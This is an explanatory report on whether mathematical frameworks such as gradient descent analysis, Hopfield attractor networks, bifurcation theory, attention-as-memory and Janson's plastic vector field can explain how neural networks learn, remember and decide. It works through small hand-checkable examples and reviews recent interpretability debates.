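# Mathematical theories of how neural networks learn, remember and decide, and whether they solve the black-box problem

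## What the black-box problem is and what would count as solving it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Its input is a set of numbers that represent something, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question, and its output is a set of numbers that represent an answer. Developers choose the general form of the function, collect examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts the settings until the outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes down the rule that connects input to output. Developers can read every setting, but they usually cannot say why the network gives one answer and not another. The black-box problem is the lack of an explanation that people can use and test for why a trained network gives the outputs it does.

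Some mathematicians think their field can help supply such an account. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced a few hours later that he was joining OpenAI. Coda Story reported that he would work on its safety team. In a TIME essay that November, *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, Tsimerman (2026) called mathematics "critical to understanding the theoretical foundation of a problem or technology". How much mathematics can help depends on the part of the problem and on how strictly we define "understanding".

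### A network small enough to read

A network's adjustable settings are called its weights. The network does its arithmetic in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. The numbers the neurons produce for a given input are the network's activations.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1, like two light switches. Its middle layer has two units, and its output adds them together with one undecided weight, v:

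h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + v·h₂

The output y should be 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose v starts at −1. With both switches on, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so y is 1 when it should be 0. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice is the squared error, here (1 − 0)² = 1.

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent: it works out the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves the weight a small step downhill. For this input y equals 2 + v, so the loss is (2 + v)² and its slope is 2(2 + v), which is 2 at the starting point. With a step size of 0.1, v moves from −1 to −1.2. The output falls from 1 to 0.8 and the loss from 1 to 0.64. Ten such steps bring the output down to about 0.11, and further steps carry v as close to −2 as anyone likes. At v = −2 the network gets all four cases right:

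| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first unit counts the switches that are on. The second is active only when both are on, and the weight of −2 then cancels the count. This network is not a black box, because it has such a short explanation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use much the same kind of arithmetic, but they have billions or trillions of weights, and training adjusts all of them at once.

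### Two meanings of "black box"

The term "black box" covers two situations, which the computer scientist Rudin (2018) distinguishes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. In one, the owner keeps the function secret. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as well as COMPAS does. Publishing the function would do much to solve this kind of black-box problem.

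In the other situation, people have full access to the network and still do not understand it. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient of a network and know the exact equation by which it learns. Few sciences have such access to what they study. They write that the obstacle is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) attributes the problem to networks being "grown" by gradient descent rather than built, so that their makers typically do not know how they perform a given task. This report is concerned with this second kind of black-box problem, because access alone does not solve it.

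The problem also depends on who is asking. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, the philosopher Zednik (2019) describes a bank that uses a network to score loan applications. An employee who sees the output 0.794 needs to know that it signals a high risk. A regulator needs to know whether a foreign birthplace raises the score, and the engineer who has to remove that effect needs to know which internal quantities produce it. A printout of the weights would not tell any of them what they need to know. Zednik calls this lack of knowledge "opacity", a word that Simon and colleagues reject, but the disagreement is over vocabulary, since both hold that the numbers are available and that having them is not enough.

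In October 2026, researchers disagreed publicly about how opaque this second kind of box is. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, used preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B to estimate that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, according to a digest of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). The two percentages measure different things, since researchers could name a job for most of the parts and still have almost no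 account of what they compute together.

### Learning, remembering, deciding

In an old story that Zednik retells but thinks is probably apocryphal, a network was trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It sorted the photographs correctly, but it had learned to distinguish the weather, because the friendly tanks had all been photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud.

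Someone who wants this explained could be asking how training produced a weather detector. The answer would be that, in the training photographs, relying on clouds lowered the loss just as well as relying on tanks. They could also be asking where the finished network stores what it learned about clouds, and in what form, or why it classified a particular new photograph as "enemy". These are questions about learning, memory and decision. *End of 'black box' AI?*, a Loughborough University announcement of a system built on a "plastic vector field", divides the problem in the same way.

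Answering one of the three questions rarely answers the others. The theory of training that Simon and colleagues hope for mainly describes coarse averages over a whole network, so it could succeed completely without explaining the decision about this morning's photograph. A heat map of the pixels most responsible for one output might well reveal that the network relied on the clouds, but it would not show what else the network has stored. Such a map can fail to explain even the single decision. Rudin shows two maps for one picture of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The maps locate the relevant part of the image without showing what the network does with it.

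### Explaining a finished network, or designing a readable one

Zednik distinguishes attempts to *solve* the black-box problem, by analysing a network after training, from attempts to *avoid* it, by changing the development method so that the resulting system is never opaque. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) divides the first group into explaining a model as a whole, explaining a single outcome, and inspecting a model, and lists "transparent box design" alongside them.

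Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design, and was still making the case against black boxes in an August 2026 interview, which Scallan published as *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026). People usually explain a complicated model by fitting a second, simpler one to its outputs. Rudin objects that if the simple model matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary, so the simple model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time misleads the other 10%. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can give a false reason for them. For example, a model that predicts rearrest may use only age and criminal history, but because both correlate with race, a simple imitation could reproduce its predictions with the rule "arrested because they are black".

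That is a strong argument against imitations, but a weaker one against an account of the network's own parts, such as the one above in which one unit counts and another cancels. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that good explanations compress what they describe, so an explanation can leave things out without being defective, provided that what it keeps is correct. A system designed to be readable still has to do the job. Rudin's evidence that such systems can do so comes largely from tables of meaningful quantities such as age and income, and Rudin grants that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision.

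### Balls and hollows

A mathematical framework is a set of definitions and assumptions from which one can derive testable statements about how a network learns, remembers or decides. Several of these frameworks use terms from dynamical systems theory, the study of how things change over time. A system's state is the list of numbers that fully describes it at one moment. A vector field assigns to every possible state the direction and speed of its next change.

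The usual picture is a ball rolling through a hilly landscape covered in something thick like syrup, so that it never overshoots. The ball's position is the state, and the slope under it gives the vector field. The bottom of a hollow is an attractor, a state towards which the system moves from all nearby starting points. The attractor's basin is the set of all starting points from which the ball ends up there. In training the two-switch network, for example, the loss (2 + v)² is a valley with its floor at v = −2, and every starting value of v lies in its basin. The picture does not cover every system, because some vector fields drive a system around a loop forever, which no landscape's slope can do. In such cases, an attractor can be a whole set of states.

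Landscapes can also change shape. Suppose a state x changes at the rate r·x − x³, where r is a tunable parameter. While r is negative, there is one hollow, at x = 0. As r rises past zero, that hollow becomes a hump and a new hollow appears on each side of it. At r = 1 the new hollows are at −1 and +1, so a ball released at 0.2 ends at +1 and a ball released at −0.2 ends at −1. This is an example of a bifurcation, a sudden appearance, disappearance or change of stability of attractors as a parameter changes smoothly.

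The landscape picture describes two different things that are easily confused. During training, the weights move and the loss is the height of the ground. In some networks that serve as memories, the weights are fixed and determine the shape of the ground, while the activations move across it. Each stored pattern is the bottom of a hollow, and a damaged copy of the pattern starts somewhere on the slope and moves downhill. The landscape may also contain unintended hollows, and an attractor that corresponds to nothing the system was shown is called a spurious memory.

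Catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network is trained further, can happen even when training adjusts only one weight. We can show this by training the finished two-switch network on a new example, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, with a desired output of 2, again adjusting only v. For this input y is 2 + v, so gradient descent raises v from −2 to 0, which makes the new answer correct. Because the old example depends on the same weight, this also changes the output with both switches on from 0 to 2, which is wrong. A network with two middle units could get both examples right by computing the absolute difference between the inputs as max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

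### Four tests

Before it is credited with solving the black-box problem, a framework should at least predict something that people can check. Simon and colleagues list "predictive" among the qualities they want from a theory of learning, and *Evaluating Explanations* requires explanations to be falsifiable. In a modest example from Goodfire's researchers, automated descriptions of neurons in ordinary language predict how those neurons behave, according to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026).

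Predicting outputs on familiar inputs is easy, though, so the second test is faithfulness under intervention, which means the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes an input or an internal part. The claim that the two-switch network "computes the difference between its inputs" predicts all four rows of the table but fails at (2, 0), where the difference is 2 and the network outputs 0. The counting-and-cancelling account correctly predicts that 0. It also correctly predicts that the output will jump to 2 if someone forces h₂ to zero while both switches are on. The test is harder to run on large networks, and according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the field has no accepted measure of faithfulness, which makes it hard to tell a real mechanism from an interpretation that people have imposed.

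Size is another obstacle, because the account of the two-switch network is exact under every intervention but does not help explain a network of a billion weights. *Unboxing the Black Box* found current research confined to toy models and small fragments of larger ones. Some later measurements go well beyond that, and they show why a result from one model is not enough. Goodfire's technical paper reports that keeping only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons in one language model, and setting the rest to zero, raised the loss by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models, with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, need for each token (a word or piece of a word). From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% but their number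 grew about twentyfold, so the smaller share does not mean that the larger model is easier to read.

The last test is control, meaning whether the framework lets anyone change the system as intended. Zednik's engineer, told by a regulator to stop the loan network from penalising foreign birthplaces, has to know what to alter. The share of needed neurons falls in all four families of standard models that inneratom-ai compared, but knowing this would not help that engineer. Control is also possible without prediction. Retraining v corrected the answer for (2, 0) as intended but did not show beforehand that the answer for (1, 1) would break.

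## Memory as attractors: how Hopfield networks store, blend and lose patterns

Unlike the two-switch network, which computes its output in a single pass, a Hopfield network has every neuron feed back into the others, so the activations keep changing until they settle. The settled state is the recalled memory. The physicist John Hopfield described the design in 1982 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, partly for this work. Earlier researchers had built associative memories, which recall a whole pattern from part of it. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, credits Hopfield with treating recall as a physical system moving toward lower energy, which makes it possible to prove that the network always settles.

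### Four neurons and one pattern

Each neuron i has a state sᵢ of +1 or −1. The weight wᵢⱼ between neurons i and j is the same in both directions, and no neuron connects to itself. Neurons update one at a time. To update neuron i, the network adds up the weighted states of the others, hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, and sets sᵢ to the sign of that sum. If the sum is zero, sᵢ stays the same.

The Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, sets the weights by strengthening connections between neurons that are active together. To store a single pattern ξ, it sets the weight between neurons i and j to the product of their entries in the pattern, wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ. For the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), this gives a weight of +1 between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4, and −1 for the other four pairs.

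The energy of a state is

E = −Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

with each pair counted once. A pair lowers the energy by 1 if its two states fit their weight and raises it by 1 if they do not. All six pairs fit in the stored pattern, so its energy is −6. Now flip the last entry, which gives (1, 1, −1, 1). The three pairs that include neuron 4 no longer fit and the other three still do, so the energy is 0. The sum for neuron 4 is −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, so neuron 4 returns to −1 and the energy drops to −6. The sums for the other neurons are 1, 1 and −1, which already agree with their states, so the network repairs the damaged entry and leaves the rest alone.

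If we reverse all four entries instead, every product sᵢsⱼ stays the same. The mirror image (−1, −1, 1, 1) therefore also has an energy of −6 and is just as stable as the original, although nobody presented it to the network. It is a spurious memory, and it attracts half of the starting points that are one flip away from a resting state:

| Entries that differ from the stored pattern | Number of states | Energy | Where the network ends |
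|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −6 | stored pattern |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | stored pattern |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | depends on which neuron updates first |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | mirror image |
| 4 | 1 | −6 | mirror image |

The energy can only fall. When neuron i flips, only the terms that contain sᵢ change, and because the weights are symmetric, those terms add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The flip changes the energy by 2sᵢhᵢ, where sᵢ is the old state. A neuron flips only when its state and its sum have opposite signs, so this change is always negative. In the example, it is 2 × 1 × −3 = −6. The network has finitely many states, so its energy cannot keep falling and the flipping must stop.

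Symmetry is essential to this argument. If neuron 1 copies neuron 2 while neuron 2 does the opposite of neuron 1, the pair cycles through its four states forever. No energy function can describe this, because the energy would have to be lower after each cycle even though the pair had returned to the same state. Updating one neuron at a time matters too. Two neurons joined by a weight of −1 that both start at +1 and always update together will flip between +1 and −1 forever. Even when the proof applies, it guarantees only that the network will reach a local energy minimum, which may be the wrong one.

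### Crosstalk and capacity

The Hebbian rule stores several patterns by adding up their products, so every weight combines contributions from all the patterns, and no pattern can be read from a single weight. Near a stored pattern, the sum hᵢ consists of a signal that holds the neuron in its correct state and crosstalk from the other patterns. For p random patterns in N neurons, with the signal scaled to 1, the crosstalk has a variance of about p/N.

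Crosstalk can also create hollows away from the stored patterns. One can form where each neuron takes the state shared by at least two of three stored patterns. In a large network, this majority vote matches each of the three in three quarters of the entries. With the usual division of weights by N, its energy is about −3N/8, compared with −N/2 for a stored pattern. The hollow is therefore shallower, but the network can still get stuck in it.

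The classical capacity is about 0.138 patterns per neuron, or 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Hopfield roughly estimated it in 1982, and Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later derived it with methods from the physics of disordered magnets. Beyond this limit, recall collapses because each wrong neuron adds to the crosstalk on the others, which causes more errors. The simple variance estimate leaves out this feedback, so it cannot explain the limit. At 0.138 it predicts that crosstalk would flip only about 0.4% of the neurons in a stored pattern.

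Dehghani lists the assumptions behind the number: Hebbian weights between all pairs of neurons, independent random patterns with equally many +1s and −1s on average, no noise during recall, and a network whose size tends to infinity. The number also includes patterns recalled with a few wrong entries. A network stores far fewer patterns if each must be perfectly stable. By the bound that Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020) cite in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, 1,000 neurons would then hold about 36. Better learning rules raise the number, and *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives the theoretical maximum as two patterns per neuron.

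### Watching memories form in 81 neurons

The Hebbian rule above writes all the patterns in at once. A network that learns gradually is harder to analyse, because its landscape changes while its state is moving. Essex, Janson and colleagues (2025), in *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network*, followed such a network of 81 neurons at Loughborough University, where researchers also developed the plastic vector field. Its neurons take continuous values, and two equations govern it:

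dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + g·Σⱼ F(ωᵢⱼ)F(xⱼ) + A·Iᵢ(t)

dωᵢⱼ/dt = (1/B)·(−ωᵢⱼ + F(xᵢ)F(xⱼ))

In the first equation, the state xᵢ of each neuron decays towards zero while the other neurons and an outside input Iᵢ push it up or down. F is a smooth S-shaped function that keeps each neuron's output between −1 and 1. The second equation is a gradual version of Hebb's rule, in which each weight ωᵢⱼ drifts towards the product of the two neurons' outputs. Essex and colleagues set B to 300, so the weights change far more slowly than the neurons' states. The other settings were g = 0.3 and A = 30.

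The training set was six random patterns of 81 entries, each +1 or −1. The network received each pattern for 12 time units, and the cycle of 72 units repeated until time 6,000. All the weights started within 0.01 of zero, so the network began without memories.

Essex and colleagues wanted to find the bifurcations that create memories, but strictly speaking this system has none, because its parameters g, A and B are constant and its 3,240 distinct weights are state variables. They therefore stopped learning at some time t, froze the weights, switched off the input, and let the neurons run on a separate recall time, t′. For each t, this gives an ordinary system with fixed weights, whose attractors they could locate. Learning time t then acts as a single bifurcation parameter, like r in r·x − x³.

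For the first training set, the only attractor until the dial reached t = 6.5 was the state in which every neuron is at zero. That state then became unstable and an attractor appeared on each side of it, a pitchfork bifurcation like the one in the r·x − x³ example. Two more attractors appeared at about t = 22.9 and another four at about t = 35.9, through saddle-node bifurcations.

In a saddle-node bifurcation, an attractor appears where there was previously no resting point. The simplest example is a state x that changes at the rate r − x². While r is negative, x falls forever. At r = 0.04, x has two resting points, an attractor at 0.2 and an unstable point at −0.2, which x leaves at the slightest push. In a system with many dimensions, the unstable point is a saddle, which repels the state along one direction and attracts it along the others. The new attractors in the 81-neuron network came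 in pairs because F treats positive and negative values alike, which gives every attractor a mirror image, as in the four-neuron network. Presenting one pattern therefore creates at least two attractors, which Essex and colleagues see as a possible source of spurious memories.

An attractor counts as a memory of a pattern only if the network reaches it from that pattern. Essex and colleagues started the frozen network from each of the six patterns, from slightly altered versions of them, and from 1,000 random states. If several patterns led to one attractor, they called it a blended memory. The results for the first training set changed a good deal during learning:

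| Learning time | Patterns with their own attractor | Patterns that share one |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 500 | 3, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2,000 | 3, 6 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| 6,000 | four patterns | 1, 5 |

At t = 200 the search found only two attractors, so most of the eight that existed shortly after t = 35.9 had disappeared. Pattern 5 had its own memory at t = 500 but had lost it by t = 2,000, although the network still received the pattern once every cycle. Training ended with four separate memories, one blend and three spurious memories.

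In a second set of six patterns, drawn at random in the same way, every pattern ended with its own attractor. The classical capacity does not explain the difference between the sets, since it is about 11 patterns (0.138 × 81) and both sets are well below that. However, the 0.138 figure is for a different kind of network, and Essex and colleagues note that nobody has a reliable estimate for theirs.

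This is an unusually complete account of what a memory is and when it forms, but it is poor at prediction. To find out which patterns will blend, one has to train the network and check. Essex and colleagues say that attractors become linked to true or spurious memories "in a seemingly random manner", and that the individual memories cannot be identified from the weights alone.

### Forgetting as a collision

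A saddle-node bifurcation can also run backwards. If r falls from 0.04 to zero in the small example, the attractor and its partner approach each other, meet and vanish, and a state resting at the attractor begins to move. Essex and colleagues saw this during training on the first set. At t = 508.9 two attractors lay very close to two saddles, and by t = 509.0 all four had disappeared. New attractors appeared elsewhere between t = 522.3 and t = 522.4.

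They then switched the trained network to a new set of patterns at t = 6,000, the usual setting for catastrophic forgetting. At t = 6,065 the attractor for one old memory and its spurious mirror image each collided with a saddle, and by t = 6,066 both attractors were gone. This took less time than one cycle through the first set. In this network the same kind of bifurcation causes forgetting within a task and forgetting between tasks, which researchers have usually treated as separate problems.

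The mechanism also explains why the memory is lost abruptly. When we retrained the two-switch network, its error on the old example grew gradually along with the weight v. In the Hopfield network, the weights also change gradually, but the memory remains until the collision and then disappears completely.

The general rule can be pictured in a space with one dimension for each weight. Surfaces divide this space into regions with different numbers of attractors, and learning traces a path through it. A network of three neurons has only three weights, so Essex and colleagues could plot the whole space. The path left the region without memories at t ≈ 48, returned to it at t ≈ 52 and left again at t ≈ 79, so the network gained memories, lost them and gained new ones.

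With 81 neurons the space has 3,240 dimensions, and Essex and colleagues computed one slice of one surface, at the moment when the path crosses it to create attractors. They observed the collisions directly, but they inferred that the path recrosses surfaces it crossed before, because it zigzags, the surfaces seem to lie close together, and everything happens in a confined space. They leave the full numerical demonstration to future work, although their summary says that they "proved" the hypothesis.

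Saddles also mark the borders between memories. To map the basins, Essex and colleagues took flat slices through the 81-dimensional space of states, started the network from a 101 × 101 grid of points on each slice, and recorded which attractor it reached from each point. In each of four slices through a saddle, the saddle lay on a border between basins. This fits the picture of a saddle as a mountain pass, where a small push decides which valley a ball rolls into. The borders have complicated shapes, and the basins differ greatly in size. On slices near the origin, the largest basins belonged to the first pair of attractors, though this may be because those attractors formed close to the origin.

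In principle, people could use this knowledge to control a network, with a learning rule that steers the weights across surfaces that create attractors and away from those that destroy them. Nobody has built such a rule. It would require the locations of the surfaces, and calculating all of them is not feasible for large networks.

### Steeper landscapes hold more

Changing the energy function does much more for capacity than improving the learning rule. The classical energy depends on the overlap between the current state and each stored pattern, meaning the number of matching entries minus the number of mismatches. The network squares each overlap and adds up the squares. Krotov and Hopfield generalised this in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition* (2016) by replacing the square with a steeper function F:

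E = −Σ F(overlap with pattern μ), summed over all patterns μ

This helps because each pattern's pull on a neuron depends on the slope of F. With 100 neurons, a stored pattern has an overlap of 100 with itself and typically about 10, positive or negative, with an unrelated random pattern. If F is a square, the slope grows in proportion to the overlap, so the right pattern pulls about ten times as hard as a wrong one. If F is a cube, the slope grows with the square of the overlap, so the right pattern pulls about a hundred times as hard and can outweigh many more wrong patterns.

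Krotov, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, derive how many random patterns such a network can hold if each neuron should have less than a 1% chance of flipping out of its correct state. With a power n and N neurons, the limit grows as Nⁿ⁻¹. For 100 neurons their formula gives:

| Power n | Number of patterns |
|---|---|
| 2 (classical) | about 15 |
| 3 | about 500 |
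| 4 | about 10,000 |

With an exponential function, the limit rises to about 2 to the power N/2, or around 10¹⁵ patterns for 100 neurons. It is less clear whether the network could restore damaged versions of these patterns. Krotov and colleagues write that the basins remain large, but Ramsauer and colleagues report that they shrink to nothing at this capacity, which would make recovery impossible. Dehghani supports the stricter view, saying that correcting errors requires a lower limit. The extra capacity also requires more storage, because a network that keeps every pattern explicitly has to store additional numbers for each one.

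### One update is one attention step

Ramsauer and colleagues adapted the exponential version to continuous values, so that it could work as a layer inside a network trained by gradient descent. For a state x and stored vectors ξ₁ to ξ_K, the energy is, up to a constant,

E(x) = ½|x|² − (1/β)·log Σ exp(β ξ_μ·x)

Here ξ_μ·x measures how well the state matches pattern μ, and β sets how sharply the network favours the best match. The first term keeps x from growing without limit. The slope of this energy is

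x − Σ p_μ ξ_μ, where p_μ = exp(β ξ_μ·x) / Σ exp(β ξ_ν·x)

The numbers p_μ are positive and add up to 1. This way of turning scores into shares is called softmax. The slope is zero when x equals the mixture Σ p_μ ξ_μ, so the update rule replaces x with that mixture:

x_new = Σ p_μ ξ_μ

Suppose the network stores (1, 0) and (0, 1) and starts from (0.8, 0.2). With β = 10, the first pattern gets a share of about 0.998, and one update nearly completes the recall. With β = 1, its share is about 0.65, so one update gives (0.65, 0.35), and further updates converge to (0.5, 0.5), the average of the two memories.

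Attention is the step in which a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, moves information between tokens. Each token produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The network takes the dot product of a token's query with each key, divides the results by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key, and turns them into shares with softmax. The output is the sum of the values, weighted by those shares. If we take the query as the state x, the keys as the stored patterns and 1/√d as β, the shares are equal to the p_μ above. If the values are also the same as the keys, the output is equal to x_new.

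In a real transformer they differ, because the values have their own learned weights. Dehghani points out that the output is still a lookup by similarity, but that this step may no longer lower this energy.

Ramsauer and colleagues also proved that the number of random patterns this network can store grows exponentially with d. The guaranteed numbers can still be small. In one of their examples, with 75 dimensions, the formula guarantees about 11 patterns. Their measurements of BERT, a language model from 2018, are perhaps more useful for the black-box problem. For each attention head (one of several attention units working in parallel in a layer), they counted how many tokens it took to account for 90% of the shares. Many heads in the early layers averaged over a very large part of the text, while heads in the last layers mostly averaged over a medium-sized group of tokens. In Hopfield terms,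 most heads were blending patterns, which the classical theory treats as a failure of recall.

### When the input reshapes the landscape

In the classical Hopfield network, the input sets only the starting state. In *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), Betteti, Bullo and colleagues let the input change the energy landscape too. Their model multiplies each pattern's contribution to the weights by a number α, which measures how strongly the current input resembles that pattern.

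A memory exists only if its α is greater than 1. To see why, look for a resting state of the form γξ, a scaled copy of the stored pattern. If the neurons respond according to the S-shaped function tanh, γ must satisfy γ = α·tanh(γ). For α below 1, the only solution is γ = 0. At α = 1.5, there are also solutions at about 1.29 and −1.29. This is another pitchfork bifurcation, but here the input controls α. When several memories exist, each is stable only if its α exceeds a second, higher threshold. When no memory's α reaches 1, the network settles at zero, which Betteti and colleagues call the confusion state. A classical network has no equivalent, because its memories exist whatever the input.

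In UC Santa Barbara's *Energy and memory*, Bullo gives the example of seeing only a cat's tail, and says that the stimulus reshapes the landscape so that the network finds the cat "no matter what your initial position". This is slightly overstated, because even when only one memory exists, its mirror image exists too, and the starting point determines which one the network reaches.

Noise helped the model respond to changes in its input. When an input was a mixture and the previous memory remained stable, the model without noise stayed in that memory after the input changed. With noise, the state escaped from the shallower energy minimum and followed the new dominant input.

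This model is appealing for explaining decisions because anyone can read off the α values and see why one memory won. But it assumes that the patterns are already stored and unrelated, and it leaves learning to later work. *A Dynamical Theory of Sequential Retrieval in Input-Driven Hopfield Networks* (2026) adds that the model does not describe how memories relate to each other or which should follow which. In *Memory flows*, Betteti, Martin and colleagues (2026) let a slow feedback signal carry the network from one memory to the next, and derive the conditions under which the sequence starts, sustains itself or collapses. They specify in advance which memories can follow which.

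### What carries over to language models

The match with attention is exact in a special case, but the memory involved is short-term. The stored patterns are the keys, which the model computes afresh from each prompt. The match therefore describes how a model looks up information in its prompt. Explaining how it stores facts from training requires a different theory.

A standard transformer has no guarantee of settling into a stable state, because it passes its activations through a fixed number of different layers and then stops. Krotov and colleagues restore the guarantee in their Energy Transformer, which has no separate values, runs its attention and memory steps in parallel, uses the same weights into and out of the memory step, and applies one block repeatedly until the energy stops falling. They show it filling in a picture of a dog with half of the image patches hidden, but nobody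 can compute such an energy for a standard language model.

Spurious memories may have a more direct counterpart in diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Krotov and colleagues link the two, arguing that a memory network with far more training examples than it can hold stops reproducing them and begins to generate new patterns. Diffusion models tend to reproduce their training images when they have few, and produce new ones when they have many. Users want new images, so an attractor that matches nothing in the training data is useful in these models.

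The forgetting mechanism is the hardest to apply to language models, because developers train them by gradient descent on a prediction loss, not with Hebb's rule. Essex and colleagues expect similar bifurcations in other recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into themselves, but say this still needs to be verified. They leave deep networks to future research. The two-switch network is a reason for caution, because it forgot an old example even though its activations had no attractors to lose.

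## A system built from a plastic vector field

In a Hopfield network, experience changes the weights, which shape the landscape, so nobody directly chooses where the attractors go. Natalia Janson, a mathematician at Loughborough University, has worked since at least 2011 on a system with no neurons or weights, in which each new experience changes the landscape directly.

Janson and Marsden presented the first version of the idea in *"Memory foam" approach to unsupervised learning* (2011). Their second paper that year, *Self-shaping dynamical systems and learning*, added a proof and a comparison with neural networks. *Conceptual model of a cognitive system* (2016) recast the idea as a model of cognition, and *Dynamical system with plastic self-organized velocity field as an alternative conceptual model* (Janson and Marsden, 2017) developed that version at length. The latest paper, *Designing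 explainable cognitive systems and explaining neural networks with plastic dynamical systems*, appeared in the journal Physica D in 2026.

Loughborough University announced the 2026 paper on 30 April. The university said the prototype learns continuously without losing past knowledge, avoids false memories, and strengthens or forgets information in a controllable way. Janson called the prototype's inner workings "fully transparent". The equations in the earlier papers are simple enough that a reader can check most of these claims by hand.

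### A rule that changes a rule

In an ordinary dynamical system the state moves and the vector field stays fixed. Janson and Marsden let the field move too. "Plastic" means that it can change shape, and two equations describe the whole system:

dx/dt = a(x, t)

∂a/∂t = c(a, η(t), x, t)

In the first equation, x is the state and a is the vector field. In the second, η(t) is the stimulus the system senses at time t. The function c is a fixed rule for how the arrow at each point turns, grows or shrinks. It acts on all the arrows at once, including those far from the current state.

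The 81-neuron network that Essex and colleagues studied also has two levels, because its weights change while its neurons' states follow the field those weights create. But its field can take only the shapes that the weights can produce. Janson and Marsden remove this restriction by assuming a field that can take any smooth shape, and they set aside how to build one. A memory is then a feature of the field, such as an attractor with its basin. It can outlast the stimulus that made it, whereas a field that a stimulus only disturbs temporarily returns to its earlier shape as soon as the stimulus ends.

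Janson and Marsden took the idea from the brain, whose connections change with experience. They conjecture that the brain's vector field obeys its own deterministic rules. Janson and Kloeden state in *Mathematical consistency and long-term behaviour of a dynamical system* that the model "does not model or explain any specific brain mechanisms or processes". The press release is worded less carefully and describes the plastic vector field as modelling how information changes "in a way that reflects how the brain processes and stores it".

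Almost any learning system fits the two equations for some choice of c, so the scheme on its own predicts very little. Testing it requires specifying c.

### The memory foam

Janson and Marsden's worked example uses a vector field that always points downhill on a landscape V, so dx/dt = −∇V, where ∇V is the slope. They compare the landscape to the foam in an orthopaedic mattress, which takes the shape of whatever presses on it and slowly recovers.

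Let U(x, t) be the height of the foam at place x, starting flat at zero. During a short time Δt, a stimulus at η presses a dent into it while the foam springs back a little everywhere:

U(x, t + Δt) = U(x, t) − g(x − η(t))·Δt − k·U(x, t)·Δt

The function g is a bell-shaped bump, highest where x = η, and the forgetting constant k sets how quickly the foam recovers. Subtracting U(x, t), dividing by Δt and letting Δt shrink to zero gives

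∂U/∂t = −g(x − η(t)) − kU

If k is zero, the dents only add up, and the foam sinks without limit. To get a landscape that settles, Janson and Marsden divide by the elapsed time and work with V = U/t. The quotient rule gives ∂V/∂t = (∂U/∂t − V)/t, and substituting the equation for U turns this into

∂V/∂t = −(1/t)·(V + g(x − η(t))) − kV

This is the memory-foam equation. Without forgetting, we can write down its solution directly. For n separate stimuli η₁ to ηₙ of equal duration, it is

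V(x) = −(1/n)·Σ g(x − ηᵢ)

So the landscape is the negative of a running average of bumps, one for each stimulus. Statisticians use the same average in kernel density estimation, where they place a small bump on every observation in a sample and average the bumps to estimate how likely different values are.

Janson and Marsden acknowledge the connection. They present two things as new, building the method into a vector field that changes continuously and a proof that covers successive stimuli that depend on each other. The proof assumes that the input's statistics do not change over time and that one sufficiently long run is representative of the whole process. V then settles into the negative of the input's probability density, blurred by the width of the bump. The blur disappears only in the limit of infinitely narrow bumps. In simulations with two streams of numbers that had similar two-peaked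 densities, both landscapes took the right shape, but this took longer for the stream whose successive values were correlated.

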